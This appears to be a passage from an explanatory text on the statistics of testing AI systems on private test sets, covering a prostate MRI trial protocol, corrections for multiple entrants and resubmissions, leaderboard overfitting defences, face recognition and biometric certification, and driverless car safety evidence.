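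They measure agreement with the "standard of care diagnosis", which is the laboratory result if there is one and otherwise the joint opinion of at least two expert radiologists. To find out how often an ordinary radiologist agrees with it, they used the 6,174 readings from the PI-CAI reader study. At the cut-off for men with symptoms or other reasons for suspicion, radiologists agreed with the diagnosis for 89.5% of men with significant cancer but only 58.1% of men without it.

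The expected agreement in a new group depends on how common cancer is there, so the protocol weights the two figures:

Q = p × Q₊ + (1 − p) × Q₋,

where p is the share of men with cancer, and Q₊ and Q₋ are the agreement rates for men with and without it. In the PRIME trial, p is 30%, so Q = 0.3 × 89.5% + 0.7 × 58.1% = 67.5%. The program passes if the lower bound of its own agreement is above Q minus a margin of 5 points. For the two screening trials the protocol uses a stricter cut-off for raising an alarm, and therefore different values of Q₊ and Q₋.

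| Trial | Men | No biopsy result | Share with cancer | Radiologists' expected agreement | Lower bound must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME (men referred for diagnosis, 11 countries) | 476 | 33% | 30% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| STHLM3-MRI (screening, Sweden) | 1,143 | 67% | 17% | 74.6% | 69.6% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM (screening, UK) | 391 | 59% | 4% | 73.0% | 68.0% |

Each trial gets its own test, because the program might be good enough for one group and not for another. Three tests give the program three chances of a false pass, so the protocol applies *Holm's correction*. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the smallest of the three p-values must be below 5%/3, or about 1.7%, the next below 2.5%, and the largest below 5%. Testing stops at the first failure. Holm's correction is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which would apply the 1.7% threshold to each p-value, but it limits the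 overall risk equally well.

The weakness of the design is its agreement measure, which is the same as accuracy and so can be high for a useless program when most people are healthy. A program that never flagged anybody would pass in all three studies, because it would agree with the diagnosis for 70% of the men in PRIME, 83% in STHLM3-MRI and 96% in IP1-PROSTAGRAM.

The protocol rules out that particular program by setting the cut-off where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest, but poor programs can still pass. Saha and colleagues simulated programs of different quality in a group where 30% have cancer, as in PRIME. One with an AUROC of 0.75 had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 73%, and agreed with 70% of the diagnoses. With 476 men, the lower bound on its agreement would be about 66%, so it would pass. It would miss 36 of every 100 significant cancers, while the radiologists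 in the reader study missed about ten. A simulated program with an AUROC of 0.85 agreed with 77% of the diagnoses, enough to pass easily, but still missed a quarter of the cancers.

A program this weak can pass because it and the radiologists use different cut-offs. Radiologists accept many false alarms to miss few cancers, and each false alarm lowers their agreement with the diagnoses. The program's cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more cancers. Saha and colleagues considered setting the program to the radiologists' specificity instead, but found that even a nearly perfect program would then agree with only 69.9% of the diagnoses. They advise hospitals to choose their own cut-off rather than use the study's, but the main test didn't examine the program at other cut-offs.

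Agreement also can't show whether the program is better than the radiologists at finding hidden cancers, because the study counts a disagreement when the program correctly flags a man whom the two experts cleared. Agreement with an ordinary radiologist is a modest standard, since two radiologists reading the same scan in the PI-CAI reader study reached the same decision only 73.4% of the time.

The protocol includes accuracy as a secondary measure and fills in the missing diagnoses by *multiple imputation*. It assumes that 3% of men with a clear scan have significant cancer, adjusts this for each man's age and PSA level, and randomly assigns him a diagnosis with that probability. It does this 100 times and averages the results, so the final confidence interval includes the uncertainty about the missing diagnoses. The result still depends on the assumed 3%. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, 229 men lack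 a biopsy, so the method would add about seven cancers to the 16 or so that biopsies found. If the true rate were 6%, it should add about 14.

A new trial can avoid the problem of missing biopsies by offering a biopsy to every man whom either the software or the radiologist flags. Researchers can then count the cancers each finds without having to biopsy men whom both clear. HospiMedica's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026) describes PARADIGM, an international trial led by University College London that is comparing AI with radiologists on prostate MRI in new patients. Its main outcome is the share of men diagnosed with significant cancer, and 45 centres in 14 countries had expressed interest in joining before recruitment began, according to EMJ's *AI vs Radiologists in Prostate MRI Cancer Detection*.

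## Many entrants and repeated submissions

The 2.5% risk of a false pass applies to one system that takes the test once. Competitions often have dozens of entrants, and a developer whose system fails usually wants to change it and try again. Each extra attempt gives an unfit system another chance to pass by luck. A developer who sees scores between attempts can also learn about the hidden cases.

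### Twenty systems on one test set

Suppose 20 companies submit systems to a hospital that requires a sensitivity above 75%, and all 20 are unfit. Each has a 97.5% chance of failing. If their results are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.975^20, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one unfit system passes. The actual chance is lower because systems that read the same scans tend to miss the same cancers. If all 20 systems were identical, it would be 2.5%. The organiser rarely knows how similar the entrants are, so the correction has to work for any degree of similarity.

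Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of passing any inadequate system to at most 2.5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With 20 systems, each is allowed a risk of 2.5%/20, or 0.125%. On a test with 100 ill patients, this raises the pass mark from 84 to 88.

| True sensitivity | Chance of finding at least 84 of 100 | Chance of finding at least 88 of 100 |
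|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 19% | 2.5% |
| 85% | 67% | 25% |
| 90% | 98% | 80% |

Many good systems fail the stricter mark. To give a system with a true sensitivity of 85% an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need about 260 ill patients instead of 132. The hospital can therefore test 20 times as many systems with about twice as many patients.

Holm's correction, which the PI-CAI-2B protocol applied to its three trials, recovers some of the lost power. Suppose five systems find 90, 86, 86, 85 and 84 of the 100 cancers. Bonferroni tests each at 0.5%, so the pass mark is 87 and only the best system passes. Holm tests the best at 2.5%/5, the next at 2.5%/4, and so on, up to the full 2.5% for the last. The pass marks are then 87, 86, 86, 85 and 84, and all five systems pass.

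Holm's method still keeps the overall risk of passing an unfit system at or below 2.5%. Suppose three of the five systems are unfit. The first unfit system to pass can have at most the two fit ones ahead of it, so it must meet a limit of 2.5%/3 or stricter. Each of the three unfit systems has at most that chance of passing at that limit, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 2.5%. Holm's method helps less when there are many entrants and few are good. With 20 entrants, the pass mark stays at 88 until ten systems have passed.

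Not every series of tests needs a correction. If a hospital has already chosen one product before the test, it faces only that product's 2.5% risk of a false pass, however many others the organiser tests. The correction matters to a hospital that will choose from the products that pass, and to an organiser who wants to announce that somebody has solved the problem.

### Why the winner's score is too high

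Suppose 20 systems all have a true sensitivity of 80%, and their errors are independent. On a test of 100 patients with cancer, the highest score will be about 87% on average. A hospital that buys the winner would expect it to find 87 of every 100 cancers, but it would find about 80. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It happens even when the test set is hidden and nobody cheats or overfits. It is worst when the test is small and the entrants are closely matched. A system that is far better than its rivals would have won without luck, so its score is nearly unbiased.

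Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks for language models. They drew a smaller set of tasks at random, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score exceeded its own score on the full set. They repeated this thousands of times and rescaled the average to the full number of tasks. They checked the method by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winners' scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 percentage points before correction and 0.73 after.

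On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks with 173 entries, the correction lowered the two joint leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. The largest correction, 3.86 points, was on a benchmark with 50 tasks. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

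Bonferroni's correction already protects a pass or fail verdict from this kind of luck, but the published score needs a correction too. A system that finds 88 of 100 cancers normally has a lower confidence bound of 80%. If it is the best of 20 entrants, the bound should have a 0.125% risk of being too high instead of 2.5%, which lowers it to about 75%. Organisers with enough cases can avoid the problem by measuring the winner on cases that weren't used to choose it, as PI-CAI's organisers could have done.

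### How returned scores reveal the hidden answers

Suppose a team has the 1,000 test scans without the answers, submits a list of diagnoses, and gets back its exact accuracy. It then changes one diagnosis from "healthy" to "ill" and submits again. If the score rises by 0.1 percentage points, that patient is ill; if it drops, the patient is healthy. By repeating this for each scan, the team can learn every answer in 1,001 submissions without looking at any scans.

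A team can inflate its score faster by combining submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which a team submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote of them on each case. Each kept guess is right slightly more than half the time on the hidden cases, and voting adds up these small advantages. After k submissions on n cases, the false gain is roughly proportional to √(k/n). *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) tested the attack on 1,000 cases. The score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, though the final entry would do no better than a coin toss on new cases. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time, which was far too fine to stop the attack.

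Honest developers can do the same by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who had 10,000 records for training and 10,000 held back for checking. Each record had 10,000 measurements and a yes-or-no label, all random, so no program could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 most strongly correlated with it in the training set. The resulting program was 63% accurate on the held-back records.

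A simple correction for the number of tries would not have caught this. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, give the usual formula for the number of test cases:

n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²),

where T is the number of programs tested, ε is the largest acceptable error in any score, and δ is the accepted risk of a larger one. The simulated analyst consulted the held-back records about 10,001 times, once for each measurement and once for the final program. With 10,000 records and a 5% risk, the formula allows for an error of 2.5 points. The actual error was 13 points.

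The formula fails because it assumes that the developer chose all T programs before seeing any score. A developer who reacts to scores tests only T programs, but could have tested many others if the scores had been different. If each test returns only "pass" or "fail", there is one possible first program, two possible second programs, four possible third programs, and 2^T − 1 in all. The correction has to cover all of these programs, because chance in the hidden cases helps decide which ones the developer tests. Exact scores make the number far larger, since each score can take hundreds of values.

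One safe solution is to use new cases for each of the T tests, but this requires T times as much data. Two well-known methods are designed to reuse the same cases by limiting what each answer reveals.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a leaderboard that shows each team only its best score so far. It updates the displayed score only when a new submission beats it by more than a step the organiser fixed in advance, such as one percentage point. The organiser rounds the new score to the nearest step before displaying it.

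Suppose a team's displayed score is 80%. It stays at 80% whether the team's next program scores 60% or 80.7%, so the team can't tell these two results apart. A program that scores 81.4% raises it to 81%. In the attack with random guesses, most submissions now return no information, and each increase in the displayed score makes another less likely.

The method works because a displayed score can rise only a limited number of times, about ten if the step is ten points. By Blum and Hardt's count, a team then learns the equivalent of fewer than 190 yes-or-no answers from 1,000 submissions. With exact scores on 1,000 cases, it would learn the equivalent of about 10,000. The tree of possible histories is therefore much smaller than with exact scores, and a correction that covers all of it is practical.

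The Ladder guarantees that, with high probability, the displayed score is always close to the true performance of the team's best submission so far. The error is at most on the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden cases. The number of submissions is inside the logarithm, so a team can submit thousands of times without much harm. No leaderboard can have a worst-case error below the order of √(log(k)/n), even when teams don't react to scores, so the Ladder is not far from the best possible.

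The Ladder still needs a lot of data. Zheng's rule of thumb, based on the cube root, is 1,000 cases for a precision of 10 points and a million for 1 point. The rule leaves out constants and logarithms, and Zheng's full inequality requires about 18,000 cases to guarantee 10-point precision with 95% confidence for a team that submits 100 times. The required number grows in proportion to the number of accounts a team has. A team that opens a new account for every submission sees every score, so the Ladder offers no protection against it.

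When Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically, only a few of the top ten changed places. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder did little harm there, but not whether it is needed. Zheng later found an attack on the automatic version that works by swapping one "yes" and one "no" answer in each submission.

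### The reusable holdout

With the Ladder, a team learns how good its best program is. Dwork and colleagues wanted to let an analyst use the same hidden cases, called the *holdout*, to answer many different questions. Their method, Thresholdout, assumes that the analyst also has a training set to use freely. It works as follows.

1. The developer proposes a program, and the organiser scores it on both the training set and the holdout.
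2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the organiser returns the training score. The developer learns only that the program isn't badly overfitted.
3. If they differ by more, the organiser returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops answering until there are new cases.

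The organiser also adds noise to the threshold. The noise is large compared with any one patient's effect on a score, so replacing that patient with another would barely change the probability of getting the same answers. A developer therefore can't use the answers to tailor a program to particular patients. Computer scientists call this property *differential privacy* and first developed it to publish statistics without exposing individuals.

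In Dwork and colleagues' simulation with random data, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the true 50%. When they made 20 of the 10,000 measurements informative, the analyst still found a good program.

The guarantee is that every answer is within a tolerance τ of the truth, with high probability, until the budget runs out. For a budget of B overfitted programs and m questions in total, the number of holdout cases has to grow roughly as

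(ln m / τ²) × √B.

So the developer can ask an enormous number of questions, as long as few of them concern overfitted programs. But the constants in the proof are so large that the theorem requires about 14 million cases for 100 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of ten points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 cases in their simulation and say that the proof's settings aren't meant for direct use.

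*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) improves the worst-case guarantees, but even these need extremely large samples before they beat dividing the data into fresh portions and using one per question. The paper proposes an alternative in which the developer guesses each answer and its margin of error from one part of the data, and uses a holdout only to check the guess. Wrong guesses make later margins wider. In the paper's tests, this method beat fresh portions at modest sample sizes, as long as most guesses were right. A hospital with a few hundred ill patients can't rely on the formal guarantee of either the Ladder or Thresholdout.

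### How much overfitting happens in practice

The theory protects against developers who try to exploit the test, but most don't. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. A program that had overfitted to the public cases would score lower on the private ones.

They found little sign of this. In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions, private scores rose along with public ones. Among the top 10% of submissions, which should be the most overfitted, the two scores differed by at most about one point. Sculley and colleagues write that this surprised them, since thousands of teams had reused the same cases. Blum and Hardt had suggested a reason. If developers use the leaderboard only to check whether a new program clearly beats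 their last one, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

The exceptions matter more for medicine. Of 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had average public scores well above the private ones. One of the five did not split its cases randomly, one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues attribute these gaps to the flawed splits and small samples rather than to adaptive overfitting. They suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against adaptive overfitting, but the median task in medical imaging competitions has 102.

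Kaggle teams also have no incentive to overfit to the public score, because they know the prize depends on unseen cases. A company whose sales depend on its score on a reused test set has more to gain from small improvements that are due to chance.

Evidence from language models is less reassuring. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard based on people's votes for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that it had let a few large companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Some versions are better than others, so part of the gain from choosing the best score is real.

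Access to the leaderboard's data also helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test with the same kind of prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but most of their data is public. The researchers recommend that the organisers publish the scores of all private versions and limit how many a company can test at once.

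Some gains come from training on the test itself. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that BART, a small, older language model, reached strong scores on several HELM leaderboard tests after being deliberately exposed to public test questions, but did not improve in general. A private test set prevents this, but it doesn't stop a company from submitting 27 versions of a model.

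### Approving updates on a reused test set

A company that sells medical software may want to update it several times a year, and each update could make it worse. Finding new patients with biopsies for every update is often impractical. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to test a series of updates on the same patients. Four of the six researchers work at the FDA, which funded the study, but the paper doesn't represent the agency's official view.

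After each test, the organiser releases only whether the update passed. This keeps the tree of possible histories as small as it can be, but the tree still grows quickly. Three updates give seven possible tests, and 15 updates give 32,767. A plain Bonferroni correction divides the risk equally among all of them, although the developer takes only one path through the tree.

Feng and colleagues waste less of the risk. They let the developer assign more of it in advance to the histories that seem likely, such as one in which most updates pass, and they reuse some of it after an approval. Suppose a hospital applies its 75% requirement to three updates, with 100 ill patients and an overall risk of 2.5%. If the risk is split equally, each of the seven possible tests gets 0.36%, and the first update has to find 87 cancers to pass. If it passes, 80% of its share moves to the next update, which then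 has 0.64% and has to find 86.

This is safe for the same reason as Holm's correction. If the approved update was fit, approving it was no error, and its share of the risk is still available. If it was unfit, a false pass has already happened, and later ones don't change the probability of at least one.

Two further variants of the method account for the similarity between updates. Successive versions of a program usually make many of the same errors, so testing two of them adds less risk than testing two unrelated programs. One variant measures this overlap within each run of rejected updates. In the other, the developer writes down a series of updates in advance, and the closer the actual updates stay to this plan, the less correction they need.

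Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer who tries to overfit. The original program was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on 100 cases, and each test had a 10% risk of a false pass. With no correction, at least one harmful change passed in 75% of the runs. By the end, the procedure indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected methods kept the risk of any false pass to 10%.

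They then simulated an honest developer who retrains a program as new data arrive, with 15 tests on 800 cases.

| Method | Average number of updates approved, of 15 tests |
|---|---|
| Plain Bonferroni | 2 |
| Reuse of risk after an approval | 4.5 |
| Reuse, with allowance for similar updates | 5 |
| Reuse, with a plan written in advance | 5.5 |

With the written plan, the last approved program had an average AUROC of about 0.80, compared with 0.75 with plain Bonferroni. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, where the program predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, but the differences were smaller. The simulations used a 10% overall risk, four times the 2.5% common in medical trials, so a stricter organiser would approve fewer updates.

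### Reusing the private set or using it once

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. The table shows how many patients the alternatives require. It uses the sample size formula for one system and assumes a required sensitivity of 75%, a true sensitivity of 85%, an 80% chance of passing each test, and an overall risk of 2.5%.

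| Plan | Ill patients needed |
|---|---|
| One program, tested once | 132 |
| 15 programs, all fixed in advance, on the same patients | about 250 |
| 15 successive updates on the same patients, with pass or fail answers and plain Bonferroni | about 570 |
| 15 successive updates, with new patients each time | about 3,700 |

For a first decision about whether to use a system, a single test is cheapest, and developers can tune their programs on other data beforehand. Once the test is over, the organiser can also publish the exact sensitivity, the results for each group of patients and the kinds of cancer the system missed. An organiser who plans to reuse the same patients in later tests has to keep these results from the developer and so, in practice, from hospitals too. Reuse makes more sense for updates to a system already in use, where the question is usually whether a small change has done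 any harm.

A company that fails its first test may also ask for another attempt. If testing stops as soon as a version passes, a new version is tested only after every earlier one has failed. As long as the company learns nothing except that it failed, five attempts mean five possible tests, and dividing the risk by five is enough. On 100 ill patients, this raises the pass mark for every attempt from 84 to 87. If the organiser tells the company that it missed the pass mark by two cancers, the next version can depend on that number, and dividing the risk by five no longer covers all the possible tests.

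## Private tests outside medicine: face recognition and automated driving

The hospital's requirement of 75% sensitivity lets a system miss up to a quarter of cancers, so one or two hundred patients with cancer are enough to test it. Software that unlocks a bank account or drives a car has to fail far less often, perhaps once in 10,000 attempts or once in 100 million miles. The same procedure works in principle but needs far more cases. Face recognition testers can easily produce millions of them, but testers of driverless cars have to wait for the cars to cover enough miles.

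### False matches and false non-matches

Face recognition software scores how alike the faces in two photographs are and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that it wrongly reports as a match. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it fails to match. If "same person" takes the place of "ill" in a medical test, the false match rate is 100% minus the specificity, and the false non-match rate is 100% minus the sensitivity. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

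The acceptable false match rate depends on the use. A passport gate performs *verification*, or 1:1 matching, which compares a traveller with one photograph. A police search performs *identification*, or 1:N matching, which compares a face with everybody in a gallery. A false match rate of one in a million is more than good enough for the gate but poor for a search through 12 million people, which would produce about 12 false matches on average.

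By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3 million comparisons between different people, with no false matches, to show that the false match rate is below one in a million. This takes only about 2,450 people, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The pairs aren't independent, though. Each person appears in 2,449 of them, and someone with a common type of face could cause many of the errors, so they provide less information than 3 million independent comparisons would.

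### The NIST evaluations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known private test of face recognition, formerly called the Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, since updated) describes the test's two current parts, one for recognising people (FRTE) and one for other analysis of face images (FATE). Both run continuously. In the main tracks, a developer may submit one program every four months, which limits how much it can learn from its scores.

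Developers send NIST their software and never see the test photographs. The instructions in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* are typical. Participation is free. A developer signs an agreement, writes the program to fit a published interface, and runs it on a validation package before submitting it. In a 2017 contest, NIST also ran the validation images itself and required exactly the same outputs as the developer's. A match shows that the program works as intended on the agency's computers.

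NIST reports how often each program fails to match photographs of the same person when its threshold is set to a given false match rate. The verification track has six scenarios, according to *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a commentary by the developer Neurotechnology on the results as of October 2026. They use photographs from sources such as visa applications, police files and border crossings. The top of the ranking changes slowly. In the March 2026 edition, the leaders were largely the same as in January, apart from a strong result for a new program from ROC, a returning developer, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

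The best face recognition programs have very low error rates. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that one program missed 0.15% of the people it should have identified, at a setting where one in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery raised a false alarm. The latest identification results, released in August 2026, include a gallery of 12 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced that its program was among the top performers.

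NIST sets no pass mark, so a buyer has to decide which scenario resembles the intended use and what error rate is acceptable there. A program's rank can change with the scenario. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that in January 2026 one company's program ranked 131st on one combination of border and kiosk photographs and 181st when border photographs showed faces turned well to the side.

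Even a government test set of this size had labeling errors. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) introduced a new collection of police photographs with more reliable identities, and false non-match rates were substantially lower than in earlier reports. In another update, NIST (2021) removed images such as tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls, and the measured rate of missed identifications dropped for every program even though the programs hadn't improved. A hospital that compared scores like the old ones with a fixed requirement could reject an adequate system because of errors in the labels.

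A single rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. In December 2019, NIST published a study of how nearly 200 programs performed across demographic groups, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. The study found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten or more, while false non-match rates differed much less.

### How the FIDO Alliance decides pass or fail

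The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops ways to sign in without passwords, sets a pass mark. Companies submit a product to an independent laboratory accredited by the alliance, and the laboratory tests it on volunteers. The rules are in the alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). One programme covers the fingerprint or face sensor in a phone or security key, and the other covers software that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document.

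The laboratory measures the *false accept rate*, the share of sign-in attempts by a stranger that succeed, and the *false reject rate*, the share of attempts by the right person that fail. These resemble the two NIST rates, but they count whole sign-in attempts, each of which may include several photographs.

| Certificate | Minimum number of test subjects | False accept rate below | False reject rate below |
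|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, levels 1 and 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% |
| Sensor, levels 1+ and 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% |
| Selfie and document, level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% |
| Selfie and document, level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7%, or 5% if the software reads the photograph from the document's chip |

A product passes if the upper bound of a one-sided 80% confidence interval is below the limit. The laboratory calculates this bound with a clustered bootstrap, as in the LumineticsGo trial, redrawing the test subjects at least 1,000 times.

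At level 1+ or 2+, 245 people who each make five attempts produce 245 × 5 × 244 = 298,900 comparisons with strangers. A product with a true false accept rate of one in 10,000 would make about 30 errors on average. In the alliance's simulation, the bound reaches the limit at 23 errors. If errors were independent, this product would make 23 or fewer about 12% of the time, and a product with half its error rate would make 23 or fewer about 98% of the time. If the alliance had required 95% confidence, the pass mark would have been about 17 errors.

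Eighty per cent confidence means accepting a nominal 20% risk of a false pass, eight times the 2.5% common in medical trials. The alliance argues that companies will aim well below the limits to be sure of passing. The consequences of an error are also limited. A phone might allow five attempts and then ask for a PIN. At the 0.01% limit, a random stranger would then have at most about one chance in 2,000 of getting in.

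If a product makes no errors, the laboratory uses a version of the rule of three, with 1.61 instead of 3 because the confidence is 80%. Twenty-five people form 300 pairs, so the bound on the false accept rate is 1.61/300, or 0.54%, and the bound on the false reject rate is 1.61/25, or 6.4%. These are just within the limits of 1% and 7%. The alliance seems to have chosen at least some limits to suit the size of the test, whereas a medical team should derive the limit from the intended use and then calculate the test size. To compensate for the small test at the levels with 25 people, the alliance requires the company to submit its own data supporting a false accept rate of one in 10,000 or lower.

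The false accept rate measures how often the software accepts strangers who make no effort to deceive it. The rules therefore add a separate test with 14 kinds of fake, and each kind may succeed at most 15% or 7% of the time, depending on the level. The rules also advise against including identical twins, so the certificate doesn't show how often one twin could unlock the other's phone. An optional test requires a false reject rate below 6% in each group by age, gender and skin tone, but it doesn't measure false accepts, where NIST found the larger differences between groups.

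The certificates are public, so a buyer can see the standard, the result and the exact software version. One from the FIDO Alliance, for version 9.0.3 of iProov's Dynamic Liveness, lists the laboratory, a measured false accept rate of 0.021%, a false reject rate of 0.14% and an expiry date in January 2028.

### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

A driverless car has no equivalent of the pairs. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe. For a fleet that has no deaths, the rule of three gives the answer. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the distance needed for 95% confidence is

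n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F = 3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That distance is enough only if no one is killed. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

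Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet that is truly 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence and 80% power, that it is safer.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Miles needed if the fleet is 20% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
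| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The required mileage drops quickly if the cars are much safer than people. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have about an 87% chance of passing a test that allows at most two deaths in about 580 million miles.

The human rate is also uncertain and changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the decline since then to better vehicles. They note that many crashes and injuries go unreported. Allowing for this uncertainty would increase the required mileage.

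### What the driving record supports so far

Waymo, which runs the driverless taxi service with the most published data, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same cities, on the same types of road, and weights the comparison toward the areas where its cars drive most. Its published crash reductions imply roughly these numbers.

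| Outcome | Crashes expected of average human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Luck can't explain differences this large. Even for the rarest outcome, the upper 95% confidence bound on Waymo's three crashes is about eight, so if the human figure of 58 is right, the true reduction is at least about 87%. The evidence is weaker for some types of crash. For example, Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, which isn't a statistically significant difference.

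Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately or claim a reduction in deaths alone. It states that it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that number applies only to a fleet with no deaths and uses the national death rate, which includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles.

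*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) supports the broader result with an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers first removed incidents that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin they had 4% more crashes, but on too few miles to draw a conclusion. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

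Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. This is sensible for estimating the effect on road safety, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software versions, so the record is strong evidence about the fleet's history but weaker evidence about the version on the road today. Waymo approves each new version through a separate internal process before release, then uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

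An average can also hide an unacceptable pattern. Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that people will also judge automated cars on negligent driving and on whether they shift risk from one group to another. A fleet that halved total deaths but killed more pedestrians could pass a test on the overall rate. Waymo's figures don't show this problem for injuries, since its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

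### Why recorded drives can't replace driving

An organiser might instead try recording difficult traffic situations and testing every new car on them. Directly showing that a car's death rate is below that of human drivers would take a random sample of recordings covering at least 275 million miles, nearly all of them uneventful.

A hospital solves a similar problem by adding extra patients with cancer to its test set, but dangerous traffic situations are harder to sample this way because the danger depends partly on the car being tested. If that car brakes earlier than the one in the recording, other drivers may react differently, and the recording can't show how. A simulator can model their reactions, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are.

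A test set made from human crashes also leaves out the mistakes that only a computer would make. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software wouldn't repeat those mistakes, but not an estimate of how often it would cause a new kind of fatal crash.

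Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations and staged tests in addition to test driving, followed by pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence accumulates. They expect some uncertainty to remain when the public starts to use automated cars.

### Lessons for medicine

Organisers of medical AI tests could copy much of the face recognition procedure. NIST runs submitted software on hidden cases, limits how often developers can submit, and compares all the programs at the same false match rate. A hospital could compare programs at the recall rate its radiologists can handle. NIST is extending the approach to general AI models in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. According to its announcement, NIST will run volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

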